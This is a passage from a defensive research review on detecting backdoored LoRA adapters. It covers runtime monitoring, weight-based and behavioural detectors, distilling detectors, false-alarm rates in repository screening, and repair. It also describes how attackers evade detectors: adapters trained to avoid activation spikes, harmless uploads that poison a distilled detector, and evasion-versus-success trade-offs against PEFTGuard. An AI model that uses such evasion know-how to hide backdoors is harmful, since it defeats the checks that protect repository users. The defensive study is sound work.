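LoRAScan, the system that Obidov, Guo and colleagues built, monitors an adapter while people use it. It watches the output of the matrix A, which turns each token's activations into r numbers. In their experiments, a trigger usually produced unusually large values at a few tokens. For each matrix it watches, LoRAScan computes

s = M × log(1 + M / ā)

where M is the largest magnitude at any token in the prompt and ā is the average. If all ten tokens in a prompt have a magnitude of 5, s is 3.5. If one has a magnitude of 5 and the other nine have 1, s is 7.6. The formula therefore gives more weight to an isolated spike than to a prompt with large values throughout.

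Before use, LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of adapted matrices whose s varies least. On 75 adapters, monitoring these matrices detected 98.5% of triggered prompts, compared with 81% for monitoring all of them and 55% for monitoring a random 5%.

LoRAScan also rejected 3.4% of clean prompts. At that rate, a service that handles 10,000 ordinary prompts a day would refuse about 340 of them. Obidov and colleagues had chosen a threshold that would reject about 0.1% if clean scores followed a bell curve, so the real scores must include many more high values than a bell curve would. They also note that an attacker could train an adapter to avoid such spikes.

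### What running the model costs

| Method | What the defender needs | Work required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle's weight statistic | adapter file | under 1 second on a CPU | score for the adapter |
| Lelle's battery | base model, labelled test prompts | 1,260 short answers (21 phrases, 60 prompts) | score for the adapter |
| CLIBE | full model, texts related to the task | 6 to 13 minutes on a GPU | score for the model |
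| Activation matching | full model, clean reference, about 10,000 prompts | fine-tuning the whole reference | ranking of prompts |
| LoRAScan | base model, adapter, 40 clean prompts | 12 seconds, then 0.03 seconds per prompt | decision on each prompt |

A single processor core could screen 100,000 adapters with the weight statistic in 28 hours, at one second each. CLIBE would take 439 days on one graphics card, even at its fastest average time of 379 seconds, which was for a small BERT classifier with two labels. Activation matching would be slower still on models of 7 billion parameters, because each adapter needs its own reference.

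Yet these methods take less work to set up for a new base model than WSD, Z-PEFT or PEFTGuard, because they don't need a new bank of poisoned adapters. Lelle's battery needs a few clean adapters to check its threshold, and activation matching needs no labelled adapters. A few hours of computation may be acceptable for a company checking one adapter before using it. A repository would have to reserve these slow methods for adapters that a weight detector had already flagged, so it would miss any backdoor that left no trace in the weight statistics.

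## Can a slower detector teach a small one?

Running a slow detector on every adapter in a repository would take too long. A defender could instead run it on a few hundred adapters and train a small, fast detector to reproduce its scores, a technique called knowledge distillation. Nobody appears to have published a distilled backdoor detector for adapters, so the case for one rests on experiments in other fields and on the known strengths and weaknesses of the slow and small detectors.

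### Learning from scores as well as labels

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its usual form, in which a small "student" model learns from a large or slow "teacher". As in ordinary training, the student learns from true labels, which here are 1 for a poisoned adapter and 0 for a clean one. It also learns from the teacher's scores, such as 0.90 or 0.60, which serve as "soft" labels.

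A classifier first computes a number z, called the logit, and then converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

T is the temperature, normally 1. A teacher logit of 2.2 gives a score of 0.90 at T = 1 and 0.75 at T = 2. Raising the temperature moves every score towards 0.5, which makes differences between very confident scores easier to learn. For example, logits of 4.6 and 9.2 give scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 at T = 1, but 0.76 and 0.91 at T = 4.

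For each adapter, training minimises

loss = (1 − λ) × H(y, p₁) + λ × T² × H(s, p_T)

Here y is the true label, s is the teacher's probability at temperature T, and p₁ and p_T are the student's probabilities at temperatures 1 and T. H(a, b) = −a log b − (1 − a) log(1 − b) is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when b equals a. The mixing weight λ runs from 0 (labels only) to 1 (teacher only). The factor T² keeps the balance between the two terms roughly constant when T changes.

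Suppose an adapter is poisoned and the teacher's logit is 2.2. Training on the true label always pushes the student's logit higher, because no finite logit gives a probability of exactly 1. Training on the teacher's score pushes it towards 2.2, and back down if it goes higher.

On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the smaller network to match the large one's scores, it made 74 errors. In speech recognition, a single network distilled from ten others kept more than 80% of their advantage in accuracy.

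These results may overstate what distillation can do for a backdoor detector. When there are many possible answers, a teacher's scores show which wrong answers are nearly right. A teacher might give a picture of a BMW a low score for "garbage truck" and a much lower one for "carrot". A backdoor detector has only two possible answers, so the teacher adds just one number per adapter.

### Why scores might help with half-learned backdoors

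That one number could still be useful when a backdoor only partly works. Some of Lelle's poisoned adapters have backdoors that fail on most triggered prompts, and a few have no working backdoor. All are labeled "poisoned", so ordinary training pushes the student to score a failed backdoor as high as one that always works. A graded target would reduce that pressure, and might make the student less likely to learn side effects of poisoned data that appear even when no backdoor forms.

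A defender may be able to get graded targets without a teacher. Whoever trains the bank of adapters knows every trigger in it, so they can measure each adapter's attack success rate and use it as the soft label. The success rate is privileged information, meaning it is available when training the detector but not when using it on a stranger's adapter.

Graded targets have a drawback for a defender who, like Sun and colleagues, also wants to catch weak backdoors. Their AdaLoRA backdoors succeed about 11% of the time, and a target of 0.11 would teach the student to treat these adapters as probably clean.

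### When privileged information helps

Distillation also works when the teacher and student use different inputs. In *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) trained a teacher on the privileged information, used it to compute soft labels, and trained a student on the ordinary features. They tested this in four logistic regression simulations, using 200 training examples with 50 features each. The distilled students learned only from the teacher's soft labels (λ = 1, T = 1).

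| Teacher's privileged information | Teacher | Student, labels only | Student, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary, when labels are noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| Noise-free copies of the student's features | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The 3 features that matter, the same for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| The 3 features that matter, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

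Each row resembles a situation that a backdoor detector might face. The top row has noisy labels, like those produced by labelling failed backdoors "poisoned". In that row, the teacher's score indicates how far an example is from the boundary, while a hard label gives only the side it is on. If the same few spectral statistics matter for every attack, as in the third row, a teacher could help the student ignore the rest. If each attack changes different statistics, as in the bottom row, a linear student would probably gain almost nothing.

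The second row is the most discouraging. The teacher had clean measurements, but its scores contained no information about the noise in the student's features, so the student could not learn to remove it. The two-point gain was not statistically significant.

A student can learn from a teacher even when it has less information than the teacher. In another experiment, the teacher used full images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, and the student used copies shrunk to 7 by 7. With 300 or 500 training images, distillation clearly improved the student's accuracy, because the small images still contained much of what it needed. The benefit shrank as the training set grew. Banks of adapters are usually small, which is when a teacher is most likely to help.

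The closest test in computer security is *Detection under Privileged Information* by Celik, McDaniel and colleagues (2016). They trained detectors with extra features that would be too slow or too expensive to collect in use. They tried distillation and two other ways of using these features, one of which estimates them from the ordinary features. Compared with ordinary training, errors fell by up to 7.7% in detecting a type of botnet, 8.6% in detecting malware traffic and 7.3% in classifying malware. These gains are modest, since an 8.6% reduction would take an error rate of 5% to about 4.6%. Celik and colleagues also warn that careless use of the extra features can make detection worse.

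Research on backdoors mostly uses distillation for other purposes. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) concerns student models whose teacher has a backdoor, and it cites earlier methods that use distillation to erase backdoors. Sun and colleagues list distillation among ideas for making PEFTGuard more efficient to train and better at transferring, but leave it to future work.

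A defender could use distillation in at least three ways, none of which anyone appears to have tested on adapters:

| Purpose | Teacher | Student | Training adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress a large classifier | PEFTGuard | logistic regression on spectral statistics | labelled bank, perhaps with unlabelled adapters |
| Replace running the model | phrase battery or another behavioural test | classifier that uses only weights | labelled bank whose adapters the defender can run |
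| Cover a new base model | behavioural test that needs no new bank | new weight classifier for that model | unlabelled public adapters |

### Compressing a large weight classifier

A defender could score every adapter in PADBench with PEFTGuard and train Z-PEFT's logistic regression on both the labels and the scores. Z-PEFT is already fast without a teacher, so this is worthwhile only if it makes Z-PEFT more accurate.

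Distilling even the improved version of PEFTGuard into Z-PEFT could raise Z-PEFT's average AUROC only slightly. On held-out attacks, PEFTGuard averaged 0.963, compared with 0.943 for Z-PEFT, which Pitzalis and colleagues trained on labels alone. If distillation transferred 80% of that difference, as it did in speech recognition, Z-PEFT would reach about 0.959. Distillation could help most on the Syntactic attack, where PEFTGuard's AUROC was 0.083 higher. On InsertSent, PEFTGuard did worse than Z-PEFT, so training on its scores could make Z-PEFT worse.

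The teacher may also be too accurate on its own training data. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that a very accurate and confident teacher produces soft labels almost identical to hard ones. PEFTGuard classifies nearly every familiar adapter correctly, so its scores on them are probably close to 0 or 1. Raising the temperature would spread the scores out, but the differences between them might be mostly noise.

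A better remedy would be to score each adapter with a copy of the teacher that had not trained on that adapter's type of attack. For example, the soft labels for Syntactic adapters would come from a copy trained on the other attacks. These scores should be less extreme, and they would show which Syntactic adapters resemble other backdoors. However, the defender would have to train the slow teacher several times.

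The choice of temperature also matters with such a simple student. At high temperatures, distillation becomes ordinary least-squares regression on the teacher's logits, so extreme values strongly influence the fit. When Hinton and colleagues shrank their student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, while larger students did about equally well at any temperature above 8.

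The student cannot learn any part of the teacher's score that depends on the directions of an update, because PEFTGuard's input includes those directions and Z-PEFT's statistics do not. That part of the score is noise to the student. Losing it could be useful if it reflected something irrelevant that the teacher had learned to recognise, such as a random seed.

The teacher can score adapters without labels, so the defender could add unlabeled public adapters to the training set. But after training on plain LoRA, PEFTGuard ranks clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. A student trained on those scores would learn the same reversed ranking, because there would be no true labels to correct it.

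### Replacing a test that runs the model

A behavioural teacher could save more computation. Lelle's phrase battery needs 1,260 short answers per adapter, or 630,000 for a bank of 500 adapters and 126 million for a repository of 100,000. If a student could learn to predict the battery's results from weights, the defender would need to run the battery only on the 500 adapters in the bank.

A slower detector can teach a small one only if the weights and the behaviour contain related information, and on Qwen 1.5B they do. Across 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters, Lelle measured a rank correlation of 0.74 between the battery's outlier gap and the spread of norms, the best weight statistic. (A value of 1 would mean that both put the adapters in the same order.) Both measures separate clean from poisoned adapters perfectly, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.31. The higher measured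 value implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 within the two groups, so the weight statistic also gives some indication of how strongly a backdoor responds to the battery. The norms may still reflect the poisoned data rather than the backdoor itself.

The relationship does not hold on Qwen 7B. The battery still works there, but none of the 19 weight statistics had an AUROC above 0.70, because the random seed affected them more than poisoning did. This resembles the simulation in which the teacher had noise-free features and the student gained almost nothing.

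No teacher can overcome this limit, because a student must give the same score to any two adapters with the same features. If half the adapters with a certain set of features have a teacher score of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the student can do no better than give them all 0.5. A teacher can help the student use its features better or learn from fewer examples, but it can't add information to the features. However, the 0.70 figure applies to single statistics. A combination of many might contain more information, but nobody has measured how much.

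The student can also inherit the teacher's mistakes. Without RFC citations, Lelle's battery missed some poisoned adapters that the weight statistic caught. A student trained only on the battery's scores would learn to treat adapters like these as clean, even though its own inputs contain evidence against them. Including the true labels would only partly correct this. At temperature 1, the loss is the same as training on a single blended label:

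target = (1 − λ) × y + λ × s

If λ is 0.5 and the teacher gives a poisoned adapter a score of 0.05, the target is 0.525. The defender already knows this adapter is poisoned, so the teacher's score makes the label less accurate.

A blind battery is therefore an odd choice of teacher for a bank with known triggers, because the defender could include each adapter's real trigger in the test. For Lelle's filters, this would take 60 answers per adapter instead of 1,260, and it would also work for triggers unlike any in the battery. A blind test is more clearly useful when nobody knows the triggers.

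### Labelling adapters for a new base model

When a developer releases a new base model, no labelled bank of adapters exists for it. In small tests, Lelle's battery worked with the same thresholds on three base models, so a defender could use it to score adapters uploaded for the new model, then train a weight classifier on those scores.

Distillation can work with mostly unlabelled data. In an image-recognition experiment, Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained a teacher on 300 labelled images and used it to produce soft labels for all 50,000 images in the training set. The student learned from noisy versions of the images, and the additional soft labels significantly improved its accuracy. Distilling from the 300 labelled images alone didn't help.

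The comparison with adapters is weak in several ways. A new base model has few public adapters at first, and most of them are presumably clean, so the student might be trained on very few real backdoors. The battery also can't label adapters for creative writing or general conversation, where the defender doesn't know what a successful attack looks like. Training poisoned adapters would solve both problems, but that is the expensive part of building a bank, and the defender would then know the labels without the teacher.

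Training on public adapters also gives attackers a way to influence the student. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) shows that a student model can be backdoored even when its teacher is clean. The attack adds a trigger to images that the teacher already assigns to the attacker's chosen class, so the student learns to associate the trigger with that class. An attacker could try this on a detector by uploading many harmless adapters that share an unusual weight pattern. The teacher would correctly score them as clean, and the student might learn to treat the pattern as a sign of safety. The attacker could then add the pattern to a backdoored adapter. Nobody appears to have tried this on an adapter detector, but the risk is a reason to train only on adapters from known sources.

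### The comparison that would settle it

Showing that a distilled student performs well wouldn't prove that the teacher helped, since Z-PEFT already performs well without one. A fair test would train the same student, with the same features and adapters, in four ways:

| Training targets | Purpose |
|---|---|
| True labels only | baseline |
| True labels and teacher scores | tests distillation |
| True labels and measured attack success | tests whether a teacher is necessary |
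| True labels and shuffled teacher scores | tests whether softer targets alone explain the gain |

The teacher's scores would be shuffled separately among the clean and poisoned adapters. Each group would keep the same range of scores, but a score would no longer be tied to the adapter it was computed for. If a student trained on the shuffled scores did as well as the properly distilled one, the teacher's scoring of individual adapters would have contributed nothing.

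All four students should then score adapters with a type of attack missing from their training bank. The teacher must not have trained on that attack either, because it could pass information about the attack to the students, and the test would no longer measure performance on an unknown attack. Hinton and colleagues saw this kind of transfer when they removed every 3 from a student's training images but used a teacher that had learned all ten digits. After they adjusted the student's threshold for 3s, it recognised 98.6% of them.

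The defender should choose λ and T using attacks held out from the training bank, never the final test. The values tried for λ should include 0, so the defender can train on labels alone if the teacher doesn't help.

Pitzalis and colleagues have already tested Z-PEFT on each held-out news attack, which provides the baseline for compressing PEFTGuard. Detecting an improvement would require more adapters than usual. With 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the average difference between Z-PEFT and the improved PEFTGuard. Scoring all the students on the same adapters would make the comparison somewhat more precise.

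Qwen 7B would be the most informative base model for testing a behavioural teacher, because the battery works there and single weight statistics do not. The defender should first use true labels to train a student that combines many statistics, with a much larger bank of adapters than Lelle's 23. If the student still scored close to chance, its features would most likely lack the necessary information, and looking for new features would be more useful than looking for a better teacher.

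## How far can a flag be trusted when screening a public repository?

Most adapters on a public repository are presumably clean, so even a detector that rarely makes mistakes could flag far more clean adapters than backdoored ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report no false positives for any of their three WSD detectors, but they tested each on only 50 clean adapters. A detector that wrongly flags a share f of all clean adapters has a probability of (1 − f)⁵⁰ of flagging none of 50. This probability falls to 5% when f is 5.8%, so the test rules out only false positive rates above about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level.

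Imagine a repository of 100,000 adapters in which 1 in 1,000 is poisoned. (Nobody knows the real share.) A detector that catches all 100 poisoned adapters, but also flags 5.8% of the 99,900 clean ones, raises about 5,800 false alarms. Fewer than 2 flags in 100 would be right. The table repeats the calculation for lower rates. The last column gives the number of clean test adapters, none of them flagged, that would support each rate with 95% confidence:

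| False positive rate | False alarms | Flags that are right | Clean test adapters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | about 5,800 | 1.7% | 50 |
| 1% | 999 | 9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% | 29,956 |

Showing that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean adapters, 60 times as many as each WSD detector had. A single false alarm during the test would raise that number to about 4,740. Even at a rate of 0.1%, half the flags would be wrong.

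These limits also hold only if the test adapters resemble those in the repository. WSD's clean test adapters come from only four datasets, all of which are also in its training bank. The test provides no evidence about adapters for translation or role-play, for example.

### Setting a threshold without knowing how many adapters are poisoned

Z-PEFT's published accuracies don't show how well it would work on a repository, because Pitzalis and colleagues decided how many adapters to flag using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a defender wouldn't know. A defender who guessed that 1 in 100 adapters in the imaginary repository was backdoored would flag 1,000, and at least 900 of those would be clean.

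Knowing n, the number of poisoned adapters, also doesn't prevent false alarms. Z-PEFT's accuracy was 92% on news adapters with the familiar InsertSent attack. Flagging exactly n adapters produces as many false alarms as misses, so if half the test adapters were poisoned, Z-PEFT flagged 8% of the clean ones. Pitzalis and colleagues describe these accuracies as a measure of how well the scores separate poisoned from clean adapters, not of accuracy in deployment.

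When validation scores overlap, WSD's threshold maximises Youden's J, which gives the catch rate and the false positive rate equal weight. That suits a balanced test set but not a repository. For example, lowering a threshold might raise the catch rate from 90% to 100% and the false positive rate from 1% to 5%. J would rise from 0.89 to 0.95, but in the imaginary repository the change would catch 10 more poisoned adapters and add about 4,000 false alarms.

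A detector's score can also look like a probability without being one. A fifth of the adapters in WSD's calibration bank are poisoned, so the odds of picking a poisoned one at random are 1 to 4, compared with 1 to 999 in the repository. Even if a score of 0.9 really meant a 90% chance (odds of 9 to 1) in the bank, the odds in the repository would be

9 × (1/999) / (1/4) = 0.036

which is a probability of about 3.5%.

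A defender who sets the threshold from clean adapters alone doesn't have to guess what share of adapters are poisoned, but needs many clean ones. If the threshold is the highest score among n clean adapters, the next clean adapter from the same source has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it, so an expected false positive rate of 0.1% would take 999 clean adapters. Lelle set the threshold this way with four clean adapters, so the expected rate is 20%, although the measured rate was zero. Lelle's rule flags an adapter if either the weight statistic or the prompt test flags it, which would raise the expected rate to between 20% and 40%.

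### Tests on public adapters

The tests of WSD, Z-PEFT, PEFTGuard and Lelle's statistics all used adapters that researchers had trained for the purpose. The public models that Zeng and colleagues scanned with CLIBE were complete text classifiers, not adapters.

The best evidence on public adapters comes from image generation. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, tested a detector on 840 popular LoRAs from sharing platforms and 840 backdoored ones of their own. The detector inserts every token in the vocabulary into four short prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and measures how strongly the LoRA responds. A backdoored LoRA should respond unusually strongly to its trigger and to closely related tokens. For most of the LoRAs, the detector uses the ratio

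score = sum of the 5 strongest responses / sum of the 20 strongest

If all 20 responses are equal, the score is 0.25. If five are 10 and the other 15 are 1, the score is 50/65, or about 0.77. For LoRAs that change the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers, the detector also uses the largest change in any token's representation.

Liu and Zhang set the threshold so that about 10% of a separate set of 200 clean LoRAs would score above it. The detector then caught 96.6% of the backdoored LoRAs and flagged 92 of the 840 public ones, or 10.95%. A stricter threshold cut the false positive rate to 5.2% but caught only 84.3% of the backdoored LoRAs. If 1 in 1,000 adapters were poisoned, fewer than 2 in 100 flagged adapters would actually be poisoned at either threshold.

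Liu and Zhang also trained 720 clean controls in the same way as the backdoored LoRAs, 120 for each of six attack settings, and the detector flagged none of them. That result alone would suggest a false positive rate below about 0.4%, but the detector flagged nearly 11% of public LoRAs. Public LoRAs probably vary in many ways that controls from a few recipes do not. Some of the 92 flags might be correct, since nobody can be certain that every popular LoRA is clean. But the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any false positive rate measured only on adapters trained in a laboratory.

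### What repositories already scan for

Repositories scan uploads, but for threats other than backdoored adapters. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes a scanner that checks every file each time its owner saves a new version. The documentation also lists scans for leaked passwords and keys, and for pickle files, a format that can run code when opened. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a tool from the security company JFrog that analyses any code it finds inside a model file, because such code is sometimes harmless. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, announced that its results now appear on Hugging Face. It lists hidden backdoors among the risks to AI models, but the specialised tools it names look for unsafe code.

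An adapter can pass all these scans and still have a backdoor in its weights. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine file types that the company's scanner checks for malicious code. The list doesn't include safetensors, the usual format for LoRA adapters. A safetensors file stores weights and labels rather than a program, so opening it doesn't run any code it contains.

When a scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face warns users and advises the owner to remove it. A repository could treat a suspected backdoor the same way, but users would soon learn to ignore a warning that was wrong 98 times in 100.

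### Attackers who know the detector

The calculations so far assume that attackers don't try to evade the detector. Sun and colleagues tested evasion by altering backdoored film-review adapters and running PEFTGuard on them. Adding random noise never hid a backdoor, even when it reduced the adapters' accuracy from 97% to 65%.

Attackers with their own copy of the detector, trained on the same data with the same settings, did much better. Each row of the table gives the average result for one kind of alteration:

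| Evaded PEFTGuard | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (unaltered) | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 34% | 94.0% | 97.1% |
| 65% | 79.1% | 97.1% |
| 87% | 57.0% | 97.0% |
| 100% | 45.5% | 96.9% |

Complete evasion left the backdoor working less than half the time, which supports Sun and colleagues' conclusion that attackers must give up a lot to evade detection. But in the middle row, 65% of the adapters evaded detection while attack success was still near 79% and ordinary accuracy hadn't changed. The standard deviation of attack success in that row is about 35 percentage points, so some backdoors must have worked much better than the average and others hardly at all.

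If 65 of the 100 poisoned adapters in the imaginary repository evaded a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%, only 35 of its 135 flags would be right. More seriously, a low score would no longer be good evidence that an adapter was safe.

Neither Pitzalis et al. nor Puertolas Merenciano et al. tested attackers who know the detector. Puertolas Merenciano et al. expect evasion to weaken the backdoor, but it didn't in Khilar's experiment with another weight-based method. A repository could train its detector on a private bank of adapters so that attackers couldn't copy the detector exactly. The experiments on PEFTGuard don't show how much this would help, because the attackers' copy was always trained on the same data as the original.

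### Screening in stages

A repository can reduce false alarms by using the weight detector only to decide which adapters need a closer test. Suppose the weight detector catches 95% of poisoned adapters and flags 5% of clean ones, and a slower test that runs the model on prompts catches 90% and flags 2%. If the two make mistakes independently, the average results for the 100,000 adapters are:

| Rule | Poisoned adapters caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
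|---|---|---|---|
| Weight detector only | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Flag if either test does | 99.5 | 6,893 | 1.4% |
| Flag only if both do | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |

Lelle's "either" rule misses almost no poisoned adapters, but it increases the number of false alarms. Requiring both flags removes 98% of the weight detector's false alarms and misses about ten more poisoned adapters. It also saves time because the slower test runs on only 5,090 adapters. At 379 seconds each, CLIBE's fastest average, this would take one graphics card 22 days instead of 439.

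The assumption that the two tests make errors independently matters more than the invented rates. Both tests might flag a clean adapter trained for an unusual task, and both might miss a weak backdoor.

The choice of slower test should depend on the adapter. A set of test phrases suits a security filter or another classifier, while activation matching may reveal more about adapters that write free text. The prompts don't always need to contain the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also set off the backdoors in its experiments, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But Lelle's "system override" backdoor responded only to close variants of its trigger, so passing a prompt test doesn't prove that an adapter is clean.

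TokenScanner could make this stage more efficient for image LoRAs, because it also ranks the tokens most likely to be triggers. Its top five included at least one real trigger token for 99.4% of the backdoored LoRAs. A tester could therefore try a few specific words instead of a general battery of tests. This wouldn't work for a trigger based on grammar or writing style.

The repository's operators also need to know how often the weight detector misses a backdoored adapter. Running the slower test on a random sample of unflagged adapters would tell them little, because only 5 of the 94,910 in this example are poisoned and a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none. They could measure the miss rate more efficiently by adding known backdoored adapters to the queue, but only for the kinds of backdoor they include. For base models on which the weight detector is unreliable, such as Qwen 2.5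 7B when the detector uses Lelle's statistics, they would have to start with the slower test.

After an adapter passes both tests, a user running it can still monitor its prompts with LoRAScan. Obidov and Guo tested LoRAScan on adapters that included some with several independent backdoors and others with multi-part triggers whose parts had to appear in a fixed order.

### Reject or repair?

If an adapter fails both tests, the simplest response is to reject it. Someone who needs that adapter could try to remove the backdoor instead. Sun and colleagues tested three removal methods on a Llama 2 7B film-review adapter whose trigger was a fixed sentence. They assumed the defender had 2,500 clean positive reviews and 2,500 clean negative ones.

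Supervised fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the clean reviews. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer good answers to bad ones. Fine-mixing combines the model's weights with those of the original pretrained model and also trains it on clean data.

| Repair | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.88% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.80% | 93.92% |
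| DPO | 0% | 64.56% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.20% | 96.12% |

DPO removed the backdoor but ruined the adapter, since guessing between positive and negative would be right about half the time. Fine-mixing gave the best balance. Without an attack, the corresponding error rate was 4.6%, so the remaining 7.2% is only slightly above normal. (One passage in the paper gives fine-mixing's accuracy as 93.92%, but this is the table's figure for supervised fine-tuning and is probably a copying error.)

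Repairing flagged adapters instead of rejecting them might also reduce the harm from false alarms. If fine-mixing affected clean adapters as it did backdoored ones, a wrongly flagged adapter would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Sun and colleagues don't report testing fine-mixing on clean adapters, and their repair results cover only one task and one kind of trigger.

Sun and colleagues tested repairs by measuring how often the attack still succeeded on 1,000 reviews containing the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test and can only repeat the screening tests. A lower score from the weight detector would be weak evidence that the repair had worked, because mixing and retraining change the weights whether or not they remove the backdoor.
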